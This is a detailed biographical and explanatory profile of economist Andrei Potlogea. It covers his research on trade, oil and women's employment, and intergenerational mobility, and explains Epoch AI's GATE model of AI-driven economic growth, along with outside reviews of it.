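# Andrei Potlogea: economist and co-author of Epoch AI's GATE model

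## Who is Andrei Potlogea, and how is he connected with Epoch AI?

Andrei Potlogea is a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh. He trained in international trade and economic geography, the study of why economic activity gathers in some places, and his academic papers concern trade, labour markets and social mobility. He co-authored the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, which simulates how investment, output and consumption change as artificial intelligence takes over tasks that people now do. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that studies the trajectory of AI, released the model in March 2025.

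Most readers will come across Potlogea's name in the dispute over how much AI will speed up economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% in total over ten years, with those who think it could plausibly push growth of the world economy past 30% a year. They describe confident scepticism as the dominant view among economists. Potlogea is therefore slightly unusual, as an academic economist with a conventional record in other fields who helped to build a model that tends to produce very fast growth.

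The public record of Potlogea's career is thin, consisting mainly of alumni lists, staff pages, indexes of economics papers and one-line author bios.

### Education and academic posts

Potlogea earned his doctorate at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona. According to *Alumni O-P*, UPF's table of former doctoral students, he completed it in July 2016 with a dissertation called "Essays on International Trade and Economic Geography". Giacomo Ponzetto and Vasco Carvalho supervised it, and his first placement was at Edinburgh. Ponzetto's curriculum vitae, CREI's *Giacomo A. M. Ponzetto*, gives the same year and placement.

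Ponzetto's interests match the thesis title. He works at CREI, a centre for research in international economics at UPF, and in the early 2010s he taught graduate courses in Barcelona on urban economics and international trade. His own doctoral committee at Harvard included Edward Glaeser, who studies cities, and Elhanan Helpman, who studies trade.

Two years before he finished, Potlogea published a working paper with Stephan Maurer on oil and women's employment. *Andrei Victor Potlogea*, his entry in the public economics research index RePEc, lists the paper in a series from the Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics (LSE). The entry doesn't list an LSE affiliation for him, so the paper is evidence of a collaboration but not of a job there.

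By about 2017, Potlogea was a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh. LSE's business blog gives him that title in the author note to a post he wrote with Wenya Cheng of the University of Manchester. The post summarised their paper on Chinese cities and trade policy for the Royal Economic Society's April 2017 conference. His Edinburgh staff page, *Dr Andrei Potlogea*, also listed him as a lecturer in August 2026.

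A lecturer at a British university is normally a regular member of the academic staff who does research as well as teaching, whereas an American lecturer often only teaches. Lecturer is the lowest of four ranks, followed by senior lecturer, reader and professor, all of which appear in the University of Edinburgh's *Academic Staff*. On an Epoch podcast in December 2025, his co-host introduced him as an assistant professor, the nearest American equivalent, while Epoch AI's notes to the episode use "lecturer" for the same job. British universities promote people largely on application, without the American tenure clock, so little can be inferred from his holding the same rank in 2017 and 2026.

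The only information about his teaching comes from the guest on that podcast, the economist Luis Garicano, who mentioned in passing that Potlogea teaches a class in international macroeconomics.

Potlogea also has an entry with the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists that publishes discussion papers, which are research papers circulated before a journal accepts them. CEPR's *Mr Andrei Victor Potlogea* identifies him as a lecturer at Edinburgh and lists one paper, from June 2023, on inequality and mobility between generations. CEPR also appoints economists as affiliates and fellows. Ponzetto has been both and Garicano is a fellow, but Potlogea's entry shows neither title, so the only connection to CEPR it establishes is that he published in its series.

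His three co-authors on the 2023 paper, Diego Battiston, Stephan Maurer and José V. Rodríguez Mora, are also on Edinburgh's staff list. Maurer had written about oil with him nine years earlier. Rodríguez Mora once taught in Barcelona, where he supervised a UPF doctorate that finished in 2004. Potlogea's academic work before and alongside AI thus involved a fairly small circle of economists, several of whom have links to Edinburgh and UPF.

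None of these institutions gives his first degree or says where he studied before Barcelona, when he entered the doctoral programme, whether he held any post before 2016, or in which month he started at Edinburgh. RePEc lists Edinburgh as his only affiliation, which is consistent with his having stayed there since the doctorate, but it indexes current affiliations and so can't rule out a visiting post in between. CEPR and RePEc both link to his personal website, the natural place to look for a fuller curriculum vitae.

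### Epoch AI and the terms of the growth debate

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models. In 2022 they published a paper on trends in training compute, the amount of computation used to build an AI model, and its success led them to found an organisation. Epoch now keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, runs its own tests of new models, and writes benchmarks. The best known is FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned. Epoch's funding comes from donations and from consulting and commissioned research for clients that include AI companies and the British government.

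Potlogea is involved in one branch of this work, forecasting the economic effects of AI. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the director, Jaime Sevilla, describes the organisation as neutral on whether advancing AI will benefit society. It makes no official policy recommendations but encourages its staff to offer their own opinions. A signed essay on Epoch's website therefore represents its authors' views, not the institution's. Epoch also warns in GATE's documentation that the model's results are not its own forecasts, because they depend on the user's assumptions.

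Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, which is a model that joins a technical process and the economy so that each affects the other. Economists know the type best from work on climate change, in which production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces production. In GATE, investment pays for computation, more computation lets AI perform more tasks, automating those tasks raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A simpler model that took AI progress as given would miss how a richer economy speeds up that progress.

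Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, the global counterpart of a country's GDP. The debate is about its growth. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), equates 20% of GWP with nearly $20 trillion, which puts the total at roughly $100 trillion.

Explosive growth means growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%. The difference is larger than it sounds because growth compounds. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and a little over two and a half years at 30%. After ten years, the world economy would be about a third larger at 3% growth and nearly fourteen times as large at 30%. The 30% threshold is a convention, and growth well below it could still break with all recent experience. At 15% a year, for example,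 the economy would double in about five years. The definition also sets no minimum duration, so both a short burst and a lasting change of pace can count as explosive, though they would affect people's lives very differently.

### The record of his work with Epoch

Andrei Potlogea's documented link with Epoch AI begins on 21 March 2025, when the organisation announced its GATE model. The announcement doesn't mention Potlogea, and its byline is "Epoch AI team". The technical paper, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), also lists only the organisation on its title page. An appendix on credit lists six "core contributors", with Ege Erdil first and Potlogea second, followed by Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett. It also credits three more people for engineering and the interactive version.

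Potlogea is second in the GATE list. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, but this list is not alphabetical and starts with the person who began the project, so the order probably reflects some judgement about who did what. The appendix gives no rule for the order, but it does describe each person's role in a sentence. It credits Potlogea with work on the technical exposition and refinements to the economic model.

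Because GATE has a collective byline, it is missing from Potlogea's RePEc entry, which runs to 2026 and contains his papers on oil and on social mobility. An economist who relied on that index would not learn that he had worked on AI.

Three months later, on 20 June 2025, Epoch published *AI and explosive growth redux* by Potlogea and Ho in its newsletter. They interpret the simulations and draw conclusions from them, writing as members of the group that made the model ("we recently released"). By then Besiroglu, who had coordinated the GATE project and co-founded Epoch, had left with three other employees to start Mechanize, a company that produces data for automating work. Sevilla reported the departure on 5 June.

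The third item is an episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, listed as released on 18 December 2025. Potlogea and Ho, whom Epoch calls "our co-hosts", interview Garicano about Europe and the macroeconomics of AI. Garicano is a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics who had spent three years in the European Parliament.

The evidence suggests that Potlogea does not hold a position at Epoch. In the author notes under the June essay, Ho is "a researcher at Epoch AI", while Potlogea is a lecturer at Edinburgh, with no mention of Epoch. The podcast notes repeat these descriptions six months later. Epoch does describe the podcast series as one in which its own researchers talk, but that description covers every episode and is weaker evidence than a note about him in particular.

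Epoch AI's team page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, does not include him either. In April 2026 it listed the staff and several outside advisors, including the economist Neil Thompson. Potlogea was also missing from the version online a month earlier. Of the six core contributors to GATE, only Sevilla and Ho were still listed. A list from 2026 doesn't show what arrangement he had while the model was being built, and the credits mention no contract, fellowship or payment. But every description Epoch has published of him gives Edinburgh as his employer, so "outside collaborator" fits best.

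It is unknown how Potlogea, an economist of trade and cities, came to join the project. There is no explanation in Epoch's announcement, the paper, the documentation or the essay. The paper's acknowledgements thank attendees of a seminar at the 15th Oxford workshop on global priorities research, the study of where limited resources would do the most good, for their comments on the work. They don't name a presenter or show that Potlogea attended.

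According to the credits, Erdil "initiated the project" and built the early prototype, while Potlogea "introduced refinements", so Potlogea probably joined after Erdil had a first version running. There is no public account of when he joined or who asked him.

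## What did he study before he worked on AI?

Before GATE, Potlogea studied why some cities and counties grow while others fall behind, and which of their residents gain. His author note on LSE's business blog lists urban economics among his interests, along with the two fields of his thesis. In his papers on China and on oil, he and his co-authors take a large change that affected some places more than others and compare how those places fared afterwards. A later paper on inequality is also local in focus but follows families across generations.

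### Trade and Chinese cities

Potlogea's job market paper, the research that a new economics PhD presents to prospective employers, is about China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. In *Trade Liberalization and Economic Development*, Cheng and Potlogea (2015) studied how easier access to the American market affected China's own cities. Most economists had studied how Chinese exports affected other countries, especially the regions whose factories had to compete with them.

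WTO entry hardly changed the tariffs that Chinese exporters paid. The United States has two tariff schedules. The ordinary one averages about 4%. The other dates from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, averages 31%, and applies to a few countries that the United States classes as non-market economies. China had paid the lower rates since 1980, but its right to them had to be renewed every year. Congress never refused renewal, though the House of Representatives voted to do so in 1990, 1991 and 1992. On average, 38% of House votes went against China between 1990 and 2001. In 1994 American firms told a government watchdog that this uncertainty was the most important issue in trade with China. WTO entry made the lower rates permanent, so a Chinese toy maker planning a new factory no longer had to worry that tariffs might jump before the factory had paid for itself.

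The threat was worse for some products than for others. Cheng and Potlogea measured it as the gap between the two tariff rates, a method they took from the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, and averaged the gaps within each industry. The method is attractive mainly because about 89% of the variation between products comes from the old schedule, and the people who wrote it in 1930 could not have known which Chinese industries would be about to boom in 2001.

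The next step was to turn industry gaps into a figure for each city. Cheng and Potlogea multiplied each industry's gap by its share of the city's total employment in 1998 and added up the results:

exposure of a city = sum over industries of (workers in the industry ÷ all workers in the city) × (tariff gap of the industry)

Suppose, as an invented example, that toys have a gap of 50 percentage points and steel a gap of 10. City A has 100,000 workers, of whom 30,000 make toys, 10,000 make steel and the rest work in shops, offices and other jobs that the tariffs don't cover. Its exposure is 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 16 points. City B has as many factory workers, but 10,000 of them make toys and 30,000 make steel, so its exposure is 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 8 points.

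A city with A's mix of industries but half as many factory workers would also score 8. This is a weakness because cities with a lot of manufacturing may have grown quickly after 2001 for reasons unrelated to American tariffs. Cheng and Potlogea calculate that about 70% of the variation in their measure comes from the mix of industries rather than the overall size of manufacturing. As a check, they also use versions of the measure that remove differences in size.

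They then compared cities' growth between 1998 and 2007. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 11% more population, 12% more GDP and 23% more employment, but no detectable difference in wages.

Much of the growth occurred outside the industries that had faced the tariff threat. For an average manufacturing industry in an average city, Cheng and Potlogea attribute only about 40% of the employment effect to the industry's own improved access to the American market. The rest came from the growth of other local industries, almost entirely those that hired similar workers. Services gained roughly one job for every two added in manufacturing. Banks expanded most in cities whose industries relied heavily on outside finance.

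A surge in demand for workers would normally raise their pay, so the wage result needs explaining. Cheng and Potlogea mainly explain it with economist Arthur Lewis's 1954 model, in which the countryside has so many underemployed people that factories can keep hiring without paying more. China's household registration system restricts migration, but less so within a prefecture, which is a main city and its surrounding area. Most of the migration they found was within prefectures. They also point out that average wages are hard to interpret when many people are moving. If newcomers earn less than existing residents, the average can stay flat even while everyone's pay goes up.

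Cheng and Potlogea roughly estimate that removing the tariff threat could account for up to half of the average Chinese city's population growth over the period, and up to three quarters of its growth in manufacturing jobs. These totals are less certain than the comparisons between cities, because the method measures how much faster the more exposed cities grew than the rest. Their own checks show that some of this difference came from activity moving from the hinterland into the central city, so China as a whole probably gained less than its cities did.

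In *Exporting out of Agriculture* (2020), Jessica Leight and her co-author Erten applied the same tariff gap to about 1,800 Chinese counties between 1996 and 2013. They also found that exports, foreign investment and GDP grew faster in the more exposed counties, which supports the main result. But their estimate is more modest, with the end of the tariff threat accounting for only about 10% of GDP growth in a county with average exposure. They dispute the explanation from rural labour. Manufacturing wages rose in their data, and farm output fell as workers left the land. In Lewis's model, farm output shouldn't fall, because surplus workers add nothing to the harvest.

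Both accounts could be right about different years. Leight and Erten's data end six years later than Cheng and Potlogea's, and the value of farm output in the exposed counties began to shrink only after 2008. Spare rural labour may have held wages down in the early 2000s and then run out.

There is no sign that a journal published the China paper. Potlogea and Cheng released a version, *Trade Liberalization and Economic Development* (2017), through the Society for Economic Dynamics, with the same findings in its abstract. In December 2025, its entry in EconPapers, an online index of economics research, linked to no later version. In their 2017 post for LSE, they drew the lesson that the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election could do economic damage by making future trade terms uncertain, even if no tariff ever changed.

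Trade is also central to *Globalization and the skilled city* (2018), a theoretical paper that Potlogea wrote alone and published in the *Journal of Urban Economics*. Over the previous fifty years, large developing countries had been catching up with rich ones, while the gaps between cities within countries had widened as well-educated cities pulled ahead. Potlogea shows that cheaper international communication alone could produce both trends.

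His model has a rich North and a poor South, each with two cities and a countryside. Urban goods require unskilled manufacturing, skilled manufacturing and management. Management clusters in one northern city, and skilled factories depend on management more than unskilled ones do. Skilled manufacturing has to stay in the North while long-distance communication is expensive. Once phones and the internet make communication cheap, skilled manufacturing starts to move to the southern city with better infrastructure. The South catches up with the North, and this city pulls away from the other southern city. The North's leading city specialises further in management and draws in more educated workers, while its less skilled city falls behind. If communication becomes cheap enough, the South's leading city eventually overtakes the North's weaker one in both skills and land values.

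The model reproduces the direction of these trends but not their size. Potlogea notes that he could have modelled other forces, such as lower trade barriers or the spread of technology between countries, in the same way and with similar results. So the paper shows that cheaper communication could have reshaped the world's cities in this way, but not that it was the main cause. One of the studies he cites on communication technology is by Pol Antràs and Luis Garicano, who was a guest on his podcast seven years later.

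### Oil and women's work

An oil discovery, like a trade deal, can transform a local economy, but most of the jobs it creates directly go to men. In 2008 the political scientist Michael Ross argued that oil wealth therefore keeps women out of work. Oil companies bid up local wages and land prices, which can drive out industries that employ women. Oil also raises husbands' pay, which gives wives less reason to take a job.

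Ross compared countries, which differ in many ways besides oil. Potlogea and Stephan Maurer used census data from 1900 to 1940 to compare 774 counties in and around Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana. Of these, 171 lay above an oil field of at least 100 million barrels, and most of the discoveries came in the 1920s and 1930s.

Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. In an invented example, the share of women in the labour force rises by 4 percentage points in counties where oil is found and by 3 points in other counties over the same years. The extra point is the estimated effect of oil. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the oil. That can't be proved, but the two groups looked alike in 1900, when hardly any of the oil had been found. About 15% of women were in the labour force in the counties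 with undiscovered oil, and about 17% in the others.

In *Male-biased Demand Shocks and Women's Labour Force Participation*, published in *Economica* in 2021, Maurer and Potlogea found that an oil discovery raised a county's working-age population by about 42%. Women's participation in the labour force rose by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 19%, and single women's rose by 3.1 points. In 1940, the only year with wage data, men earned about 32% more in oil counties than in comparable counties, and women about 7% more. The new jobs for women were mostly in shops and personal services, and tended to be in lower-paid occupations.

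Maurer and Potlogea conclude that single women account for the whole effect. Many employers at the time refused to hire married women or dismissed women who married, so it makes sense that wives would respond less. Still, the conclusion is a little too strong. The estimate for married women is a rise of 0.9 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero but doesn't rule out an effect. About 72% of women in the sample were married, so if that estimate were correct, married women would account for roughly two fifths of the overall increase.

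The finding also changed as the paper developed. Maurer and Potlogea (2014), in *Fueling the Gender Gap*, found no effect on women's labor force participation or marriage. Maurer and Potlogea (2017), in *Male-biased Demand Shocks and Women's Labor Force Participation*, still found no net effect on participation, but explained that more young women married, which tended to keep them at home, while the growing service sector offset this by creating jobs for other women. In the published version, the overall effect on participation is positive, and the effect on marriage is confined to young women and too small to matter much for employment.

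Maurer and Potlogea don't explain the change in the main text of the published paper, but they had handled the data differently. In 2021 they counted every county equally instead of giving more weight to populous ones, as they had in 2014. They also narrowed the sample from everyone over 14 to people aged 17 to 65, and dropped an adjustment for counties next to an oil discovery. For 1910 to 1940 they used complete census records that had recently become available. Any of these choices could have moved a small estimate, and it is unclear which one did.

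A study can easily miss an effect of 1.4 points, so the change matters less than it seems to. None of the three versions found the fall in women's participation that Ross's argument predicts. Maurer and Potlogea warn that their result may not apply where women can't take service jobs. Ross had noticed that the harm seemed absent in countries where women commonly worked in services.

### Inequality and the "Great Gatsby curve"

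Where incomes are more unequal, children's incomes tend to depend more on their parents' incomes. The economist Alan Krueger named this pattern the Great Gatsby curve. American inequality has grown sharply since about 1980 without a clear fall in mobility between generations, even though the curve seems to imply that rising inequality will make a society more rigid. Battiston, Maurer and colleagues (2026) try to explain this mismatch in *The Short and Long Run Dynamics of the Great Gatsby Curve*, the latest version of a paper that Potlogea co-wrote.

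They needed data on many places over several generations. For the early period they used American censuses linked by name and age, which let them find a boy living with his father in one census and find him again as an adult twenty years later. The links cover 1880 to 1900, 1900 to 1920 and 1920 to 1940, but leave out women, most of whom changed their surname on marriage. Censuses before 1940 didn't record income, so the researchers estimated each man's income from his occupation, state, race and age, with a separate adjustment for farmers. For the modern period they used existing county figures, based on tax records, that compare parents' incomes in 1996–2002 with their children's in 2011–12.

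They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. They used two statistics to measure how strongly sons' incomes depended on their fathers'. The intergenerational elasticity is the percentage difference in sons' incomes associated with a 1% difference in their fathers' incomes. It averaged about 0.36 across counties in the early period, so a man whose father earned 10% more than a neighbour earned, on average, about 3.6% more than the neighbour's son. The rank-rank slope is the equivalent measure for fathers' and sons' positions in the national income distribution. A higher value of either statistic means less mobility.

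*The Great Gatsby Curve*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that uses data from several countries, measures upward mobility by how strongly income growth favours poorer people. By that measure, more unequal places have more mobility, not less. The two findings are compatible because poor people's incomes can grow quickly while families' income rankings stay much the same.

Battiston and colleagues found that the curve already existed in the early twentieth century. In 1900, 1920 and 1940, as today, the more unequal counties had more persistence. They then asked whether counties that became more unequal also became less mobile. They couldn't compare historical and modern figures directly because the income data come from such different sources, so they ranked the counties in each period from 0 to 100, once for inequality and once for persistence, and tracked how each county's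 ranks changed.

| Sons' outcomes compared | Change in persistence rank for each one-place rise in inequality rank |
|---|---|
| 1900 and 1920 | 0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 1920 and 1940 | −0.02 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 1940 and 2011 | 0.12 |
| 1920 and 2011 | 0.13 |

Over twenty years, there is no reliable link between changes in inequality and changes in persistence. When ordinary measures replace ranks, counties where inequality grew between the 1920 and 1940 comparisons became slightly more mobile. Over seventy years or more, the expected relationship appears, but it is weak. A county that rose ten places in the inequality ranking rose a little over one place in the persistence ranking. Battiston and colleagues describe the long-run slope as about two thirds of the slope across counties at a single date, but their coefficients (0.13 against 0.33 to 0.39) imply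 between a third and two fifths.

They conclude that stable mobility since 1980 doesn't rule out a later fall, because in the past the effects of inequality took much longer than a few decades to appear. If inequality stays high, they expect mobility may fall substantially. That worry is reasonable, but the study can't settle it because it relies on county ranks, which wouldn't change if inequality rose by the same amount everywhere. It can show what happened to counties that became more unequal than others, but not the effect of a rise in inequality across the whole country.

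The authors became more careful between versions. In 2023, in *The Dynamics of the “Great Gatsby Curve”*, they reported that the link between changes in inequality and mobility was consistent for education, even over twenty years. The 2026 abstract leaves this result out. In the abstract of an earlier draft of *The Short and Long Run Dynamics of the Great Gatsby Curve*, they wrote that they "solve this puzzle" by measuring the relationship "for the first time". By 2026 they only "tackle" it, and they cite studies of Sweden and Spain that had already found such a link.

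## What is GATE, and what did he contribute to it?

Potlogea helped explain GATE and refine its economics, but there is no public record of exactly what he changed. Ege Erdil started the project and, according to the credits in *GATE*, played a central role in the main theoretical ideas. Anson Ho calibrated parameters and coordinated outside feedback, Jaime Sevilla worked on the engineering and writing, and Matthew Barnett helped with the writing and parameter settings. Edu Roldan led the engineering.

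The paper doesn't list the refinements, so there is no basis for crediting any particular equation or feature to Potlogea. Two passages hint at how the team divided the work. The appendix on solving the model contains a bracketed note, left in by mistake, about a conversation with "Ege", who had said that GATE needs a different method from the ones economists normally use. The note suggests that Erdil knew the solver best and that a colleague was writing it up. A footnote on how slowly workers change jobs cites several studies of trade shocks and local labour markets, the literature to which Potlogea's paper on Chinese cities belongs. Both passages are unsigned, so he may have written either, both or neither.

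IDEAS, a website that draws on RePEc's index, lists nine authors for *GATE*, with Potlogea second. However, his personal entry leaves the paper out.

### From investment to digital workers

GATE's central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used for AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Buying more chips increases effective compute, as does paying for research into better chips or better algorithms. Better algorithms immediately make every existing chip more useful, while better chip designs only help with new purchases.

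All three have diminishing returns. At the default settings, doubling spending on algorithm research speeds up algorithmic progress by only about 10%, and each doubling of algorithms' efficiency slows further progress by about 20%. Progress also slows as algorithms approach a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency.

Buying chips in a hurry is expensive because factories and suppliers can't expand overnight. Economists call the extra expense an adjustment cost. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, GATE's default settings multiply the normal price by

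((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Adding 10% to the stock in a year therefore costs about a third more than normal, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. Adjustment costs for ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, are much lower, and adding 100% in a year costs only 50% more than normal. By the model's formula, an economy that spent the equivalent of its whole capital stock on new capital in one year would turn about 73% of the money into usable capital. Epoch AI's documentation has this backwards, stating that about 70% would be lost.

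Compute is then used to train and run AI models. Training a larger model widens the range of tasks that AI can do. Running the model supplies "digital workers", each defined as the amount of computation needed to do one person's work on a task.

GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy from the easiest for AI to the hardest. When the simulation starts in 2025, AI can do 10% of them, and the largest training run has used 5 × 10²⁵ effective operations (single calculations by a chip, adjusted for the quality of the algorithm). The share starts to rise when training reaches around 10³⁰·⁵ effective operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15% of all tasks, until AI can do every task at 10³⁶·⁵ by default. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training, but it takes a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run the model to replace a tenfold increase in training.

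The figure of 10³⁶·⁵ comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computation needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the human brain. It is very uncertain, and GATE's users can choose anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Epoch lists this threshold among the settings that matter most, along with the returns to research and the point at which automation starts to rise.

The computation needed to run a digital worker also varies widely by task. The easiest task takes 10¹⁵ operations per worker per year, based on early software for recognising printed characters. The hardest takes 10²⁴, based on an estimate of how much computation the brain does. GATE starts with about 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI. That would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only ten thousand on the hardest, even if AI could already do it.

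Human and digital workers together make up the economy's combined labour, T. Output, Y, depends on combined labour and on the stock of ordinary capital, K:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

A is productivity, which stays constant. Doubling combined labour without adding capital raises output by about 57%. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips, research and capital, and the loop starts again.

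The social planner, an imagined decision-maker, chooses all saving and investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner discounts the future by 5% a year and gives less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer. In the default version, the planner also knows in advance how automation will unfold, so massive investment can make sense years before it pays off.

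No formula gives the best plan directly, so a computer starts with a guess and keeps adjusting it until the plan stops improving, a method known as gradient descent. Epoch AI's newsletter article *How close is AI to taking my job*, written about a year after the release, describes GATE's version of this method as "clunky". The method can settle on a bad answer, so Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result still appears.

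Using a planner meant the authors didn't have to guess how AI companies will compete. The disadvantage is that GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, and one representative household stands in for everybody. Much of Potlogea's earlier research was about who gains when an economy changes, which GATE can't be used to study.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

Most production needs many tasks at once, so GATE doesn't simply add up the work done on different tasks. A hospital with software that can read unlimited scans can still treat only as many patients as its nurses can look after. This is an example of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, in which tasks whose productivity lags behind the rest hold back total output.

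The formula for combined labour is

T = ( ∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

where Tᵢ is the amount of human and digital labour on task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks from the easiest (0) to the hardest (1). The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how easily one task can replace another. It is always negative in GATE, and the further below zero it is, the more a shortage of labour on one task holds back everything else. The default is −0.65, and users can choose from −5 to −0.2.

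Bottlenecks also depend on what happens to people whose tasks AI takes over. By default, they all switch immediately to tasks that AI can't yet do, which relieves the shortage there. At the other extreme, nobody can switch. The paper describes these workers as leaving the labour force for good, but in the equations they stay at their old tasks alongside the digital workers and make little difference once digital workers are plentiful. The authors consider neither extreme realistic. They included both to show the range, because anything in between would have made the planner's problem much harder to solve.

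The formula makes it possible to work out how much bottlenecks matter, although the paper doesn't give the figures below. Imagine an economy without AI whose workers are spread evenly across tasks. AI then takes over a share f of the tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them. Because ρ is negative, these tasks drop out of the sum, and combined labour depends only on the tasks that people still do. It rises by a factor of

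- (1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ) if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks
- (1 − f)^(1/ρ) if they don't

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers don't move | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers don't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times | 2.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times | 16 times | 1.6 times |

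These are upper limits, since AI labour is never really unlimited. They also apply to combined labour, and output rises by less unless capital grows too. With the capital stock unchanged, the 5.8-fold increase in labour would raise output only about 3.1-fold. The paper's own example does not make this distinction clear. It gives a 2.25-fold increase in "total output" when ρ is −0.5 and AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of tasks. That figure is correct for combined labour if no workers move, but output would rise only about 1.7-fold with the same capital.

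At the default value of ρ, output can still expand greatly despite bottlenecks when AI can do only half of all tasks. At −5, if workers don't move between tasks, unlimited AI labour on the same half adds only 15% to output. The evidence for the default is fairly weak, because it comes from a review of studies of how easily the American economy substitutes capital for labour, rather than how easily one kind of work can replace another.

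### The three add-ons

Potlogea and Ho explain that the team introduced three add-ons because the default predictions were too aggressive to be plausible. Each add-on is an optional setting, off by default, that introduces a force likely to slow growth. The add-ons may well be the refinements mentioned in the credits, but Potlogea and Ho say only that "we" introduced them.

The R&D wedge is an add-on that accounts for AI companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research. Competitors copy good ideas, so companies invest less than would be best for society. The wedge makes the model's planner underestimate what research will achieve. At the default setting of 8, the planner treats research spending as if only an eighth of it counted. It sticks to its original plan even when research turns out better than expected. In the paper's appendix, the wedge doesn't reduce the actual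 returns to research, but Epoch's documentation describes it as lowering both actual and expected returns, which would slow growth more.

Investor uncertainty removes the planner's perfect foresight. In Epoch's example, investors start by assigning a 50% chance that AI will never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it will eventually do everything. Once AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility. The paper's formula keeps the other two in proportion, raising them to 60% and 40%, while the documentation splits the lost 50% evenly between them, giving 55% and 45%. In either case, the most optimistic belief always turns out to be true in the simulation, though doubt can delay investment.

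The remaining add-on, labour reallocation frictions, is the extreme setting in which workers can't change tasks. The paper includes this in the core model and lists only two add-ons, while the documentation lists three, as do Potlogea and Ho.

### Limits, reviews and later versions

The GATE paper acknowledges many omissions, which don't all push the results in the same direction. The model ignores training data, which could run short or be costly to collect, especially for physical work, so its timelines could be too optimistic. Its list of tasks is fixed, so new kinds of work for people can't appear, and AI always moves through the list in the same order. The model also doesn't distinguish between mental and physical tasks, so it doesn't account separately for the need for robots.

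GATE assumes no productivity growth outside AI, which makes its results more conservative. AI can improve chips and algorithms in the model, but it can't speed up research in medicine, materials science or any other field. Without AI, output per person in the model would eventually stop growing. GATE leaves out wider productivity growth partly because it would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the planner's calculation would become very difficult.

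Effective compute is also a simplification. The paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond roughly 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations, but GATE doesn't include this limit. At its default settings, full automation requires a training run of at least 10³⁰ actual operations, even if algorithms have improved as far as GATE allows and models run for as long as is useful. If the limit is near the lower end of that range, the default path to full automation wouldn't be possible with current methods.

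Epoch has published reviews of GATE by two outsiders. The economist Ben Golub calls it "an impressive achievement" and expects its treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark for economists. He particularly likes its distinction between better algorithms, which improve all existing chips, and better hardware, which improves only new ones. He also praises its attention to physical limits and bottlenecks, which he thinks technology leaders often neglect. He would recommend the paper for a general economics journal or a leading macroeconomics journal.

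His one real disagreement is with the idea that an economy can accumulate digital workers. Running copies of an AI model can be switched on or off at any time, so in his view algorithms and specialised hardware are what accumulate. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that "labor accumulation" is a metaphor and argues that other approaches would give similar predictions. If so, the dispute is mostly about how to describe the model.

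Golub's concern about ρ is more serious. GATE keeps it constant, but the relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves. He suggests that an AI system might start out doing routine tasks for experienced staff and end up supervising or replacing them. He thinks many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. The table above supports him, since moving ρ within GATE's own range can reduce the increase in labour from nearly sixfold to little more than twofold. The GATE paper acknowledges that a single constant value is too simple, and cites the same study by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs that Golub recommends.

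He also wants the model to cover taxes, subsidies and the possible harms of AI. The R&D wedge only accounts for a reason companies might do too little research. Golub points out that they might also do too much, because they don't bear all the harm from risks such as political instability or losing control of weapons.

By contrast, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticises GATE for being too conservative. He found even its fast scenario much slower than his own median expectation. He spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, and as far as he could tell, its assumptions amount to ignoring the possibility that AI will become much faster or better than people. This is fair as a description of the production side, where more compute adds digital workers but a digital worker never does a task better than a person could. Research in GATE also depends only on funding,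 so more capable AI doesn't directly make research more productive.

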